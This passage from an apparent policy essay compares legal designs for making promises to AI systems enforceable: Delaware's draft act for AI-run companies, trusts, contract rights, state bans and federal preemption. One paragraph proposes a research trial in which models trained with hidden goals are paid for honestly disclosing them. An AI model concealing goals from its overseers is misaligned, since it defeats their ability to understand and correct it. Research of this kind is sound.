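Critics have mostly attacked the protection for owners. The member would not be liable for the debts of an adequately funded AIC except in cases of, for example, fraud, deliberate lawbreaking or business that the member should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reported that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considered this too generous. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asked why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer network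 in the *Terminator* films. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* pointed to a possible conflict of interest, because the official who would run the scheme is promoting it with the founder of the firm building it.

The protection may be weaker than either side assumes. Jenkins reports that another commentator, Ann Lipton, doubts it would work. One reason for doubt is that the member must add money whenever the AIC needs it to remain adequately funded, and creditors can enforce that duty. If an AIC with $100,000 caused $500,000 of damage, its debts would exceed its assets, and the victim could argue that the member must supply at least the missing $400,000. But another section frees the member from the AIC's debts, so a court would have to reconcile the two provisions.

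The draft leaves other issues unresolved. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets prices and hires staff. An AIC in the trial could deal only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity and not an individual. Read literally, the draft would prevent an AIC from running a shop like Luna's, because it could not sell to ordinary customers. Quinn also raises the question of transparency, since many records companies gave regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law.

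On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Meyer for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives, though Democrats take over the House in January. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill. It will need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes a tax.

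### Comparing the designs

| | AI as contract party | Trust | AI-run company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sue the developer | The AI, through a lawyer | The enforcer, or the attorney general if charitable | The company's member (Delaware draft) |
| Possible under existing law | No | Mostly | Unclear |
| Idaho and Utah | Blocked | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Tennessee | Needs a law that names AI | Probably allowed | Depends on whether a manager must be a "person" |
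| Ohio's bill | Blocked | Uncertain | Blocked, because AI could not be a manager |

*How to Integrate Conscious AI into Society* (2025) compares public support for two of the models behind these designs. It averages answers from older surveys and gets 47% support for protections like those for animals and 40% for a status like that of companies. The second figure is hard to interpret because the average includes a survey in which 71% of respondents agreed that humans may own and trade artificial beings, which is hardly support for AI rights. Still, the order matches the other surveys, in which protection from mistreatment was more popular than property and contract rights.

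The trust is the best choice for the promise. An AI-run company is more likely to attract money and lobbyists, but its appeal is commercial, and consumer advocates would have good reason to oppose the liability shield.

### Commissions, trials and expiry dates

A legislature that is not ready to pass any of these laws could appoint a study commission. In Delaware, this led to a draft bill within a year. Delaware News (2025) reported in July that a joint resolution had opened a path to a trial but that the state still needed legislation. By the end of the year, a subcommittee of the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) was preparing to turn its ideas into a draft. The subcommittee studied business and proposed a new kind of business, so a commission on promises to AI should also include trust lawyers, safety researchers and consumer advocates.

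The trust would suit the kind of small trial that AI Frontiers recommends, and might not need a new law. Researchers could train 20 models to have hidden goals known to the researchers, then offer each model $5,000 for honestly disclosing its goal, or up to $100,000 in total. They would tell half the models about a funded trust and give the rest an informal promise. If the trust produced no more honest answers than the promise, a legislature would have less reason to act.

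An expiry date makes a new law easier to support, but it can weaken promises made under that law. An AI that expects payment in five years has little reason to rely on a law that lapses in three. The statute could solve this by keeping those promises enforceable after it expires. Delaware's draft instead lets the legislature amend or repeal the rules for every existing AIC at any time.

### Narrow bans and federal law

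A sponsor could combine a trust law with a ban on the rights people fear most. AI Frontiers suggests that a state worried about marriage could ban only marriages between humans and AI, including any performed elsewhere. Neither that ban nor one on AI voting would affect the $100,000 promise. Even a ban on AI bank accounts would leave the trust intact, because the trustee holds the money. These bans would change little in practice, but they would let legislators support a limited measure while voting against AI citizenship.

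Congress could override the state exclusion laws, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over conflicting state law. It could use its power over interstate commerce to make certain promises to AI systems enforceable, and state judges would have to apply that rule, although Congress could not order Idaho's legislature to repeal its ban. The Federal Arbitration Act similarly requires state courts to uphold many arbitration agreements that state law would void. Congress would need to say clearly that it meant to displace state law, since courts are often reluctant to infer this.

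### Would a small step lead to full personhood?

Opponents can cite evidence that some people want limited measures to be a first step. According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make the AIC Act permanent if the trial goes well. *How to Integrate Conscious AI into Society* recommends starting with restrictive arrangements and moving to full civil rights. The Nonhuman Rights Project argued in its chimpanzee cases that New York's pet-trust law showed animals could be legal persons.

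New York has allowed pet trusts since 1996, but in 2022 its highest court still refused to treat Happy the elephant as a person entitled to liberty. The drafters of an AI trust law could make courts more likely to rule the same way about an AI by stating in the law that the trust gives the AI no legal status.

Defenders of AI-run companies can reply that corporations have owned property for two centuries without gaining a vote in state or federal elections. But Fenwick Island, a Delaware beach town, has let companies and trusts that own property there vote in municipal elections, with a human casting the ballot. A state that authorized AI-run companies could add a sentence to the statute barring them from voting in local elections too.

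Political spending would be harder to control, because corporations have a constitutional right to it. Delaware's draft does not try to limit political spending by AICs, and a court might strike down such a limit. The slippery-slope objection is therefore stronger against an AI-run company, which could gain rights that a legislature cannot take away, than against a trust that pays out $100,000 and then ends.
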